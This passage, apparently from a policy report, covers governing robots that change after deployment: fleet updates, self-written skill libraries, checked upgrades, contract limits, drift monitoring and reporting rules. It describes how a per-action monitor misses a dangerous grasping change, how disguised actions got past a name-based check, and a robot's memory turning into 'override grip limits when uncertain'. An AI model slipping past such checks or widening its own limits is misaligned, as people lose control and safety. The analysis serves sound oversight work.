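Any shared update can put the same fault in every machine. Fleet learning can also spread a problem from one place to all the others. If staff at one warehouse routinely mark careless movements as successes, robots in other warehouses may start to move carelessly too.

Makers reply that the same channel spreads fixes. A fleet can receive a fix overnight, whereas a mechanical recall may take months and never reach some owners. Waymo's school bus fault supports this only in part. Installing the fix took 12 days, but Waymo had found the first known case 44 days before installation began, and the faulty software had been released a month before that. Fast delivery does little to shorten the time a company needs to notice a fault, understand it and test a fix. Companies that can deliver fixes quickly are also tempted to skip the staged release when a fix is urgent,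 although a rushed fix can introduce a new fault.

Fleet learning complicates repairs. Restoring last month's weights removes the bad behavior, but the recordings that caused it are still in the training data, so the next retraining may bring it back. A complete repair would require finding and excluding those recordings. In a federated system, the server has never held them, so every site would have to search its own data.

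### What existing rules would cost in speed

Requiring approval for each significant release, as the vehicle and medical device rules do, would work for dated central releases. But it would end weekly updates to any function the approval covers, because makers would save up their changes for a few large releases a year.

A predetermined change control plan would take far less time, at least for testing whether the robot does its job. The 120 phone-packing trials on two separate robots amount to about six robot-hours, so a maker could repeat them for every release in an afternoon. The maker could compare each version with both the original and the best so far, which would have caught the two tasks that got worse with eight robots. So few trials cannot rule out rare injuries, however, and the plan would still have to rely on fixed limits on speed and force to prevent them, with evidence that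 the limits work when the new weights control the robot.

Less frequent updates do not always hurt learning. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots succeeded 86.7% of the time when they received a new policy every 500 training steps, compared with 75.0% when they received one every 100 steps and 80.0% every 1,500. All these intervals are far shorter than a month, so the effect of a monthly check on learning remains unknown.

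Auditing the maker's process would not delay individual releases. For fleet learning, the audit should cover the server that selects which versions go out and the instructions that define a successful attempt, including what operators do about near misses. A safety case would be more demanding. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that the safety argument for an automated vehicle must always remain valid after deployment, so weekly releases would require renewing it every week. Recall would need numbered versions, stored copies of earlier weights and a record of the training data for each version, all of which take storage space but hardly any time.

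The strictest option is to require a long record of use. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation of one million operating hours and at least two years' experience for the two highest safety levels, with even minor changes documented. The fleet of 1,000 robots could supply the hours in 100 days, but a maker that updates its software weekly would release about 100 versions in the two years.

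A maker could compromise by keeping most customers' robots on a version with 300,000 clean hours and trying new versions on 100 robots at sites with trained staff. Far fewer people would be exposed to an unproven version, but those 100 robots would need 300 days to accumulate as many clean hours on the next version.

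## Robots that modify themselves

When a robot modifies itself, the change happens on that one machine, often while it is working, and takes effect without anyone releasing it. In fleet learning, by contrast, every new version passes through a server, where the maker can hold it back.

### Weights, memory and skills

A robot can change its own weights by continuing to train while it works. After an attempt at a task, it calculates how its error depends on each weight and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error:

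*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η* × *g*ₜ

Here *g*ₜ is the gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and *η* sets the size of the step. One step makes hardly any visible difference. After thousands of steps, the robot is running a network that nobody has tested, and it may have lost abilities it had when it left the factory, because all its tasks share the same weights. A month of practice at stacking plates could make it worse at carrying a full cup. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of overwriting a foundational problem for neural networks, with only partial remedies so far.

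Robots can also turn experience into standing rules. Some keep a record of events and periodically condense it into general knowledge, a step called consolidation. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a robot records that a glass shelf flexes and that it should grip lower there. That note is harmless, but if consolidation turns it into "override grip limits when uncertain", the robot has allowed itself to squeeze harder everywhere, without any change to its weights.

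A robot can also write new skills and keep them. One example is ASPIRE, the research system that learned to approach a radio on a table from other sides. The chip company NVIDIA and several universities developed it.

### How ASPIRE builds its library

ASPIRE's language model builds its programs from a fixed set of commands for perception, planning and movement. The system records the inputs and result of every command, along with camera images from just before and after. When a program fails, the model can use these records to look for the command that went wrong, rewrite that part and try again. If it keeps revising the same flawed approach, a search procedure makes it write several different programs and uses the best ones as the starting point for the next batch.

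A repair that works becomes a proposed skill, a short text that describes the symptoms of the failure, the fix and when to use it, sometimes with sample code. A fresh copy of the model then tries the original task with the proposed skill. The system adds the skill to its library only if this copy succeeds and the skill uses only permitted commands.

That check is narrow. In one set of simulated tasks, ASPIRE had 15 practice layouts per task. Even 15 successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that a skill fails less than about 18% of the time, because a skill with an 18% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 15 (0.82¹⁵). ASPIRE also checks each skill only once, when adding it to the library.

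Lu and colleagues tested ASPIRE's library by letting the system collect skills from 90 short simulated tasks, then giving it ten new, longer tasks, each in two altered forms. ASPIRE could write one program for each, without any debugging. It succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for an earlier robot-programming system and 4.7% for ASPIRE with an empty library. The language model had the same weights with the full and empty libraries, so the improvement between them came from the library's text.

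The library did not help every task, however. The table shows the average and three individual tasks, with 50 trials of each.

| Task | Empty library | Skills from 25 tasks | Skills from 50 tasks | Skills from 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 altered tasks | 4.7% | 13.7% | 21.5% | 30.5% |
| Both moka pots on the stove | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Soup and tomato sauce | 78% | 68% | 2% | 70% |
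| Mug on two plates | 16% | 28% | 8% | 0% |

Success with the soup and tomato sauce fell from 78% to 2% as the library grew, and then mostly recovered. Chance may explain part of this, since the system wrote only one program per task for each library size. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that old entries can become stale or misleading and hurt individual tasks. An owner's robot might suddenly become bad at a familiar job after learning an unrelated one.

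A better language model also changes what the robot does. Those results came from Claude Opus 4.6. With the later Claude Opus 5.5, and with debugging allowed, ASPIRE succeeded in 97.9% of trials on the long tasks. In another test, the robot had to push a plate to a stove with a bowl and a box in the way. It never succeeded with the older model. With the newer one, it pushed the bowl and the box aside first and succeeded in 84% of trials. This worked in a simulator, but on a real counter, pushing a bowl aside could spill hot soup.

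ASPIRE has also learned on real hardware. A two-armed robot driven by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to solve a Rubik's Cube on its first attempt, which lasted 51 minutes, but solved it on the next two. Over the three attempts, the average time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes to three, while the model wrote itself notes on how to support the cube and recover when it slipped. The robot was not yet improving unattended, because a person still gave the initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene.

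### What vehicle regulators have said

Vehicle regulators have discussed vehicles that learn while in use for more than five years. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a speaker at the UN working party GRVA raised continuous learning in an individual car, as opposed to a whole fleet, as an issue for regulation before May 2021. The motoring federation FIA (2021) said that self-learning functions should not be allowed in operation.

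According to the session report reproduced with UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA agreed with the FIA about online learning, meaning learning in use. OICA also supported GRVA's view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval under Regulation No. 156 before deployment. The United States questioned whether AI needed regulating at all.

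GRVA returned to the subject in May 2023, when it discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper by CLEPA and OICA, the associations of car suppliers and carmakers. France welcomed the principle that makers should validate software and then freeze it. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, advised GRVA to consider a general ban on online learning features in vehicles. He also warned that updates to map data could make driver assistance worse, although these updates don't change the model's weights.

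In June 2024, the vehicle forum adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). This non-binding guidance recommends that makers validate AI systems before deployment, and that updates from AI functions not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. On-board learning again raises the problem of small changes that add up, since no single training step is significant.

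According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the UN paper that treats a retrained system as a new version needing fresh assessment also states that regulated vehicle safety systems do not learn through incremental training in the field. This describes current industry practice and would not by itself stop a manufacturer from training its systems that way.

The forum's working group on AI is unlikely to add a ban soon. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum extended the group's mandate by a year in June 2026, and the group plans to submit its reference document in June 2027. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* covers risks throughout a system's life, including those in monitoring it during use. But under the drafting guidance, contributors should keep the language conceptual and avoid prescriptive guidance.

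An earlier draft, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, defined AI-based systems as connectionist systems (neural networks) trained with machine learning. A library of written skills does not fit that definition. If the final document keeps the definition, it might cover ASPIRE's language model but not the library that changes what the robot does.

### Learned and learning AI in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the clearest distinction. It separates learned AI, which is static, from learning AI, which adapts in its operational environment, and calls for different ways of assuring the safety of each. The distinction depends on whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control.

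Safety assurance for learned AI can be part of design and validation, the FAA explains in a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. Learning AI is harder to assure because it may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA also regards small drones as a good place to gain early experience with AI, so rules for learning machines may well develop for drones before airliners.

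The EU's aviation agency, EASA, addresses the problem through configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) lists this among the evidence it wants for AI and stresses that a model's behavior cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The paper has no separate category for learning in service. But a drone that retrained itself in flight would land with a different configuration and training data from those its maker had documented, so the evidence for its approval would no longer match the drone. EASA is still developing its rules. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and published a new draft of its guidance in June 2026.

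### What a freeze would have to cover

For a robot that keeps notes and skills, the command to the motors depends on more than its sensors and weights:

*a* = *f*(*o*, *θ*, *m*)

Here *m* stands for everything the robot has written down for itself. Freezing *θ* alone does not stop the robot's behavior from changing. In Lu and colleagues' long-task test, *θ* stayed the same while changes in *m* raised average success more than sixfold. An inspector who compared hashes of the language model's weights from before and after would have found no difference.

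Regulation No. 156 defines software broadly enough to include *m*, since notes and skills are digital data. But its procedures begin when a maker plans an update, and the maker does not plan the robot's changes to *m*. The FAA's distinction works better, because a robot that adds to its library is adapting in its operational environment. But the roadmap applies the test to "a given algorithm". ASPIRE's language model alone would count as learned AI even though the robot adapts, so the test has to apply to the whole robot. The EU Machinery Regulation has a similar gap, because its limits on self-evolving behavior refer to machine learning, and it is unclear whether that includes writing notes.

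Freezing *m* completely would make a home robot nearly useless, since it has to remember where the plates go. Facts can change behavior just as much as instructions can, so letting the robot store only facts would not solve the problem. For example, if the robot wrongly records that nobody uses the back stairs, it may leave a box on them.

A better rule would depend on what a new entry allows the robot to do. The robot could record without review that the plates have moved to another cupboard, because it would handle them as before. An entry that changes how fast the robot moves, how hard it grips or how close it comes to people would need the same review as new weights with that effect.

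### Who is responsible when nobody made the release

Product law assigns duties to people and companies, such as the maker that sends out an update or the dealer that modifies an imported machine. When a robot writes itself a new skill in someone's home, several parties have contributed. The maker built the learning system, another company may have supplied the language model, and the owner requested the task it was learning.

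The FAA roadmap warns that treating AI like a person obscures who is responsible for safety, and holds that AI "is not accountable for anything". The designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns the responsibility to someone else.

The maker is the best default choice for who is responsible for a robot's self-taught behavior. It decided to sell a machine that changes itself, it set the limits on those changes, and it is usually the only party that can turn the learning off. An owner who asks for something reckless should share the blame. Makers cannot foresee every skill a robot will pick up, but owners can foresee even less, which is a reason for makers to restrict the learning. If makers were not responsible for self-taught behavior, they could avoid liability by releasing fewer updates and letting their robots learn more.

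The law could achieve this by treating the decision to let a robot learn as the release decision. The maker would then have to assess in advance the whole range of changes it permits, much as the FDA expects for automatic changes under a predetermined change control plan. The maker would be responsible for any change within that range, and for any change outside it that the maker's limits failed to prevent.

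### Checking each new version before the robot uses it

A robot could keep acquiring new skills but use them only after they pass a series of checks. In April 2026, Qin, Luan and colleagues tested this in *Governed Capability Evolution* on a simulated arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. For each skill, they prepared six new versions that were ordinary improvements and eight that had deliberate faults, such as moving too aggressively, requesting wider permissions or making it harder to recover from a failure.

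A new version went through these steps:

1. The system compared it with the current version. It checked whether the rest of the software could still use it, whether existing safety policies still covered it, whether it behaved similarly, and whether the robot could still recover if it failed.
2. The new version ran by itself in a test environment.
3. It ran in shadow while the current version controlled the arm.
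4. The system activated it, monitored it, and restored the old version if problems appeared.

Comparing a new version with the old one matters because a limit on individual actions can miss a dangerous change. Qin and colleagues describe a new grasping skill that uses 40% more force and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. The procedure for recovering from a failed grasp depended on that check, but a monitor that examines one action at a time detects no problem because every grasp stays below the hard force limit.

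The experiment compared this process with never upgrading and with activating every new version immediately. It ran each approach through six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds, which set the random variation in each run. An activation counts as unsafe if the new version later behaves unsafely.

| Approach | Task success in final round | Unsafe activations in final round | Policy violations in final round |
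|---|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Upgrade immediately | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Upgrade after checks | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The safety difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003). The spread around the 60% average is very wide, as one would expect if nine of the 15 runs ended with an unsafe version in control and six did not.

The benefit of upgrading is less convincing. Checked upgrades raised success by 1.9 percentage points over never upgrading, about a quarter of the 7.4-point gain from upgrading immediately. These figures don't support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that their process preserves most of the benefit. Results varied enough between runs that the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance, and so could the gap between checked and immediate upgrades (*p* = 0.094). In this experiment, an arm that never changed was just as safe as one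 with checked upgrades and succeeded almost as often.

Shadow deployment detected regressions that the isolated tests had missed, and these made up 40% of all regressions detected before activation. One fault, unstable retrying, appeared only with live timing. The researchers calculated from the experiment's records that about 6% of activations would have been unsafe without shadow deployment.

Rollback was less reliable. After activation, the researchers disturbed the arm with noisy sensors, delayed movements and objects in unfamiliar positions. Restoring the previous version returned it to safe operation in just under 80% of attempts. A simulator can also reset an arm instantly, while a real robot might have to change versions while holding a pan of hot oil.

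The checks were designed to find these kinds of faults, yet the initial comparison missed six of the 24 faulty versions, which were left for later stages to catch. A robot's own learning could produce faults that nobody had thought to check for. The researchers also supplied the new versions, so they tested the checks, not a robot that writes its own skills. But speed shouldn't be an obstacle, since the checks before activation took two to five seconds per version in the physics simulator.

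### Fixing what a robot is allowed to do

In July 2026, some of the same researchers proposed in *Governable Individuals* that a robot's competence could grow without limit as long as its authority stayed fixed. Before the robot starts work, its operator would approve a machine-readable contract setting out the robot's purpose, what it must never do, its capabilities, what kinds of memory it may keep, which bodies it may control and who may update it.

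A cryptographic hash of the contract would serve as the robot's identity. Unlike a hash of the weights, it would stay the same while the robot learned and change only when someone changed the contract.

A separate program would examine every action the robot proposed. If *E*(*a*) is the effect of action *a* and *B* is the set of effects that the contract permits, the program allows the action only if

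*E*(*a*) ∈ *B*

Suppose the contract lets a kitchen robot handle dishes indoors. The robot could learn a better way to hold a wine glass without anyone's approval, and the system would log the change. If it learned a skill that involved opening the front door, the program would block the skill until the operator signed a wider contract. The signature would appear in a public log.

The check examines an action's effects rather than its name because names are easy to disguise. In a software test, Qin and colleagues tried 32 disguised attacks on several versions of the check. A version that examined only action names let 75% of the attacks through, while one that traced what each action touched let none through.

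Two simpler alternatives did not work in tests. Teaching small language models a specific prohibition mostly made them more cautious in general. When behavior was tested from outside, two leading models from different companies gave identical answers to all 24 questions, so such a test would not reveal that someone had replaced one with the other.

The guarantee holds only if the program determines effects correctly. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is unsolved for open-ended actions, and that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. They recommend limiting the robot to a fixed set of commands whose effects software can trace, which also limits what the robot can learn.

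Physical effects make the problem even harder. A program can verify that a gripper never exceeds a set force, but to verify that a tilted kettle will not scald anyone, it would probably need a neural network to locate people. The check would then depend on another learned system.

The contract could also be wrong, and someone has to decide when to widen it. Qin and colleagues warn that people who must sign too often will stop paying attention. That seems especially likely at home, where an owner who just wants a chore done will approve whatever the robot requests. The signature might then do more to shift blame from the maker to the owner than to prevent accidents.

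The authors have a stake in the proposal because they built AEROS, the research system they use to illustrate it, and the tests come from their own companion report. They disclose this in the paper, although its formal declaration lists no competing interests. They also wrote *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of control, and describe it as part of a seven-paper research program that also includes the April experiment. They know of no demonstration that takes one robot through its whole working life under such a contract.

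### Freezing or bounded learning

For cars, freezing the software is the better rule. A fleet can pool its experience centrally, so a single car gains little from learning on its own. A car with its own version would also never drive enough to show that the version was safe. Regulators and carmakers already agree on this, so it is surprising that the UN has not adopted a binding prohibition.

Homes differ more than roads do, and a robot that cannot adapt to a particular kitchen may not be worth buying. The April experiment found little benefit from checked upgrades, but ASPIRE's library improved success on new tasks more than sixfold. A complete ban on learning would give up a large benefit if gains like ASPIRE's carried over to real homes.

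A robot can use separate software for learning and acting. ASPIRE does most of its debugging in simulation. A home robot could record a failure, work out a repair in a simulator and send the proposed skill to its maker, which would test it and release it like any other update. The owner might wait a few days for the robot to learn to open an awkward drawer, but the maker would have decided to release the skill and could withdraw it from every robot that had it.

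Learning that takes effect immediately should be limited to small adjustments, such as remembering where things are or fitting an approved skill to a particular dishwasher. It should also follow the restrictions suggested for a household robot's change control plan, such as fixed speed and force limits and no untested tasks with blades or hot liquids. The software that recognizes people and the software that checks new skills should stay frozen, because a mistake in either could let other dangerous changes through.

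Within those limits, written skills are easier to govern than changes to weights. An inspector can read a skill, see when the robot added it and delete it without touching the rest. With weights, the only practical remedy is to restore an earlier copy, which also removes everything useful the robot has learned since. Deleting a skill is not always simple, because the robot may have used it to develop later skills. The maker would need to record which skills depend on which and, after removing one, retest those that depended on it.

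## Behavior that changes without a declared update

A robot with frozen weights and no ability to write its own skills can still behave differently after a year in use. Its surroundings change, its parts wear, and the people who supervise it change how they work. Rules triggered by a software update help little with these changes, so regulators have to rely on measuring what machines do in service.

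### Where drift comes from

Suppose a hospital robot carries linen and medicine between wards. Its commands (*a*) depend on its sensor data (*o*), its weights (*θ*) and what it has stored (*m*), so *a* = *f*(*o*, *θ*, *m*). If the hospital lays a glossy new floor, reflections change the sensor data, and the robot may start braking for obstacles that do not exist.

In 2020, hospitals had a similar problem with software that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model stayed the same, but it issued more alerts because the patients had changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of the first COVID-19 patients, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients overall.

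Wear affects both the formula's input, *o*, and the movement that follows its output, *a*. A camera knocked two degrees out of line misplaces an object one meter away by about 3.5 cm, so *o* is wrong. A loose joint leaves *o* and *a* unchanged, but the gripper misses the commanded position. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists wear and changing conditions of use among the things that affect a vehicle's software and sensors over its life, and says periodic roadworthiness inspections were not designed for systems this complex.

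Stored records change *m*. For example, a robot that has recorded an empty corridor every night for six months may start to take the corners there faster, even on a night when a patient is standing there.

People also change the machine's behavior. A site manager can raise the robot's top speed from a menu. A robotaxi company can double the number of cars each remote assistant looks after, which leaves less time for each answer. In January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin drove past a school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. A UK paper of October 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, fleet management and the remote shutdown of a feature. It suggests considering how a vehicle must perform when expected support does not arrive.

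Finally, a supplier can replace *θ* in its data center without changing the model's name. Qin and colleagues know of no documented robotics incident caused by this, but they note that one leading family of robot models has cloud and on-board variants that are nominally the same model.

### Why a rule about updates misses it

UN Regulation No. 156, FDA's test for a new 510(k) and the EU Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification all depend on a change to the product. A new floor or an overworked remote assistant can make a machine perform worse without changing the product. Its software identification number (RXSWIN) stays correct, and the hash of its weights still matches the manufacturer's register.

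A replaced cloud model is a harder case, because somebody decided to make the change. A device maker that builds on such a model should assess a new version like any other change to its software. But this duty helps only if the maker learns of the replacement in time, and the robot's own files won't show it. The duty is similarly weak for changed settings. The maker approved the whole range of speeds in the menu, so moving from one end to the other counts as ordinary use.

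A rule could instead take effect when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the reason. Somebody then has to set the limit in advance and take the measurement.

### Repeating a fixed test

The simplest way to measure such changes is to have the robot repeat a fixed set of tasks at intervals. If it grasped 90% of the test objects when the maker approved the release and grasps 85% now, the cause is chance or a change in its hardware, its memory or the model it calls.

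For the same reason, a fixed test cannot reveal a change in the surroundings. If suppliers redesign their packaging but the test objects keep the old design, the score will hold steady while the robot drops more boxes in the aisles. The maker also needs results from real work, and comparing the two helps to locate the cause. If the robot does worse at work but not in the test, the cause is probably its surroundings or its supervisors. If it does worse at both, engineers can feed recorded test images directly to the model. Unchanged outputs would suggest worn hardware.

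A maker can also monitor the sensor data itself, which doesn't require knowing whether the robot succeeded. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested this on chest X-rays from before and during the arrival of COVID-19, and found that accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether the incoming data had changed. A change in the data is also a poor guide to whether performance has fallen, since a glossy floor changes every image the robot sees but may do no harm.

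### Adding up small signs

Test scores vary from day to day, so a maker has to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. A cumulative sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does this by adding up small excesses that would mean nothing individually:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of failures in test *t*, *μ* is the normal number, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum never falls below zero, so a long run of good results cannot offset a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold, *h*.

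Suppose a robot attempts 400 test grasps a day and normally fails 40 of them, with a standard deviation of 6. The maker sets *k* at 3 and *h* at 30. Then a finger pad wears smooth, and the average rises to 46 failures. Ten days might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 44 | 47 | 41 | 50 | 45 | 48 | 43 | 52 | 46 | 47 |
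| Sum | 1 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 26 | 29 | 33 |

The alarm goes off on day 10, although no single day's failure count looked unusual. A rule that triggered only on days with more than 58 failures, three standard deviations above normal, would take more than a month on average to detect the change.

A lower threshold detects decline sooner but raises more false alarms. These are approximate averages for the same robot:

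| Average failures per day | Wait for an alarm, *h* = 24 | Wait for an alarm, *h* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (no change, so the alarm is false) | 10 months | 27 months |
| 43 | 26 days | 37 days |
| 46 | 8 days | 10 days |
| 52 | 3 days | 4 days |

Wear and memory differ between machines, so each robot needs its own chart. One false alarm in 27 months is tolerable on a single chart, but a fleet of 1,000 robots would produce more than one a day. Raising *h* to 52 would reduce that to about one a month for the whole fleet, but detecting the worn finger pad would then take about 18 days instead of 10.

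The testing also occupies the robot for more than two hours a day, at 20 seconds for each of 400 grasps. An owner would probably agree to a weekly test at most, so the ten days would become ten weeks. Counting failures in ordinary work takes no extra time, but a week of awkward deliveries would then look like a decline in the robot's performance.

The chart is also of little use for detecting changes in rare injuries. If 1,000 robots work 10 hours a day and seriously hurt someone once every 100,000 hours, the fleet injures about three people a month. If the danger doubles, the expected number rises to six. But even with no change in the danger, about 8% of months would have six or more injuries, so the maker could not be sure after one such month that anything was wrong. Drift monitoring therefore has to count the events that come before injuries, such as hard contacts, emergency stops and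 dropped loads.

### Has the supplier replaced the model?

A maker that suspects a silent replacement can treat the question as a comparison of two samples. It sends the model a set of fixed requests, stores several answers to each, and later sends the same requests again. If *K* is the average similarity between pairs of answers, the difference between the old sample *A* and the new sample *B* is

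*D* = *K*(*A*, *A*) + *K*(*B*, *B*) − 2*K*(*A*, *B*)

When both samples come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the samples as within them, and *D* is close to zero. To set a threshold for suspicion, the maker shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates *D* each time. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the maker concludes that the model has changed. If the model has not changed, there is a 5% risk that the maker will wrongly conclude that it has.

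Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a test of this kind on language models in *Model Equality Testing*. It typically detected an altered model 77% of the time, using an average of only 10 answers per request. They then examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A supplier may compress a model to save money and still consider it the same model, so a difference need not mean deception.

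In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) propose a method that costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones. They request a single word fragment from the model and record the probabilities it assigned to the candidates. This detected changes as small as one step of further training, but it works only if the supplier discloses those probabilities.

A robot maker could apply the same idea to movements by sending a few hundred recorded scenes to the cloud model every night and comparing the commands it returns. But a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run weekly, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the maker would need a stricter limit or a cumulative chart.

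A replacement model can pass such tests unnoticed, as Qin and colleagues found with two models that gave identical answers. It could match the old model on every recorded scene but differ when a child crawls under the table. Even when the tests detect a change, they don't show whether it is dangerous. The maker would learn more with less effort if a contract required the supplier to give notice of changes and attach an exact version identifier to every response. The maker could then use the tests to check that the supplier was complying with the contract.

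### What makers of automated vehicles must report

The EU already has a detailed monitoring rule in force for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs their type approval, separates monitoring (the data a maker gathers) from reporting (the part it passes on). The maker must notify authorities without delay of a critical occurrence, defined as a collision with the system engaged that leaves someone needing medical assistance, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a certain threshold.

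The maker has one month to report certain problems that it must remedy, including driving outside the conditions the system was designed for and failing to reach a safe stop when necessary. It must also report, by the same deadline, changes made to deal with a newly discovered unreasonable risk.

The yearly report is the part best suited to detecting drift. It must give figures per hour or kilometer of automated operation and show that the system's safety in use is consistent with what the maker demonstrated before sale. It also covers maintenance problems, misuse and tampering. The effects of a worn sensor or a change in traffic could appear in the report even if nobody had updated the system.

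The yearly list covers contact with remote operators only where it relates to major failures, so a company that halved its remote staff could leave that entry blank. The maker processes the data before anyone else sees them, though it should tell the authority how. Approval authorities, market surveillance authorities and the Commission can request the underlying data.

These duties have so far applied to small fleets, because the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles capped registrations at 1,500 per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds the technical requirements for approving automated valet parking in unlimited numbers and leaves the reporting duties unchanged.

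UN Regulation No. 185, which has not yet taken effect, extends similar duties to many more countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the vehicles it covers, from light quadricycles to buses and trucks; the list includes no warehouse robots or drones. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, describes three layers of reporting in the draft of the parallel global regulation: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Makers must also investigate what they find and use it to reassess the hazards, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the US law firm Sidley. These findings feed back into the safety case.

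The details are still unsettled. In October 2026 the UK told the responsible UN group that the definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent and that the reporting templates had missing rows and undefined units. The European Commission proposed measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, confidentiality rules for shared data, and an explicit link from findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes both papers. The proposed link matters most for drift, because a report of a decline is of little use if no one has to reconsider the approval.

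The Commission also wants makers to report leading indicators, which measure risky situations before anyone is hurt. It tested two on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large US driving study. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. The drivers in that study were human, however, and recognizing a crash in a recording is easier than detecting that a fleet's driving has become slightly riskier over several months.

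UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed in cars that still need an attentive driver. It has separate sections on monitoring the systems' operation, system information and software identification, so it does not rely on version numbers alone.

The United States has no equivalent of the yearly report. Under a 2021 standing order, NHTSA requires named makers and operators to report crashes that meet set criteria and involve automated driving or the more advanced driver assistance systems. Consumer Reports wants the agency to collect mileage too, because crash counts alone cannot show whether a system is getting worse. If a fleet's crashes rise from 20 to 30 a year while its mileage doubles, its crash rate has fallen by a quarter. The global regulation will not apply in the United States unless the government adopts it, which Sidley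 considers very unlikely.

### What makers of medical devices must report

The EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closest to writing a drift test into law. Its definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance, even if there was no update and no one was injured. Makers must actively collect data throughout a device's life. Under Article 88, they must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. They must decide in advance how they will identify such an increase and over what period. A maker could meet that requirement with a cumulative sum chart. Makers must report serious incidents within 15 days in general, within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and within two days for a serious threat to public health.

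FDA relies more on reports of individual events. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a maker generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. A malfunction includes any failure to perform as intended, which is broad enough to cover drift, but the maker must become aware of the drift before it has to report it.

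In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, without proposing new requirements. It said that changes in patients, clinical practice and data inputs could worsen performance, and asked what methods hospitals and manufacturers already use to detect these changes.

| Rules | Sudden harm | Gradual decline | Who receives the reports |
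|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Without delay | Yearly report | Approval and market surveillance authorities, the Commission |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Prompt notification | Periodic report | Approval authority |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | 2 to 15 days | Trend report, if the increase is significant | National authorities |
| FDA, 21 CFR Part 803 | 5 working days or 30 days | No general duty | FDA |

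### What the reports on AI devices show

Studies that follow a model that is never updated find that its performance declines over several years, though not always on the most obvious measure. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis et al., 2017) tested seven models, built from one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals, on admissions from the following nine years. The models remained good at ranking patients by risk but increasingly overestimated that risk. A hospital that treated patients whenever the estimate passed 20% would have treated more and more of them unnecessarily, and tracking the ranking score would not have revealed the problem.

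Adverse event reports provide rougher evidence. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 safety events involving devices with machine learning. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of them, which supports monitoring sensors as closely as model weights. Only 7% involved how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to cause harm.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 authorized devices to 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Such early recalls suggest faults present from the start more than a slow decline in performance, although makers may also watch new products more closely.

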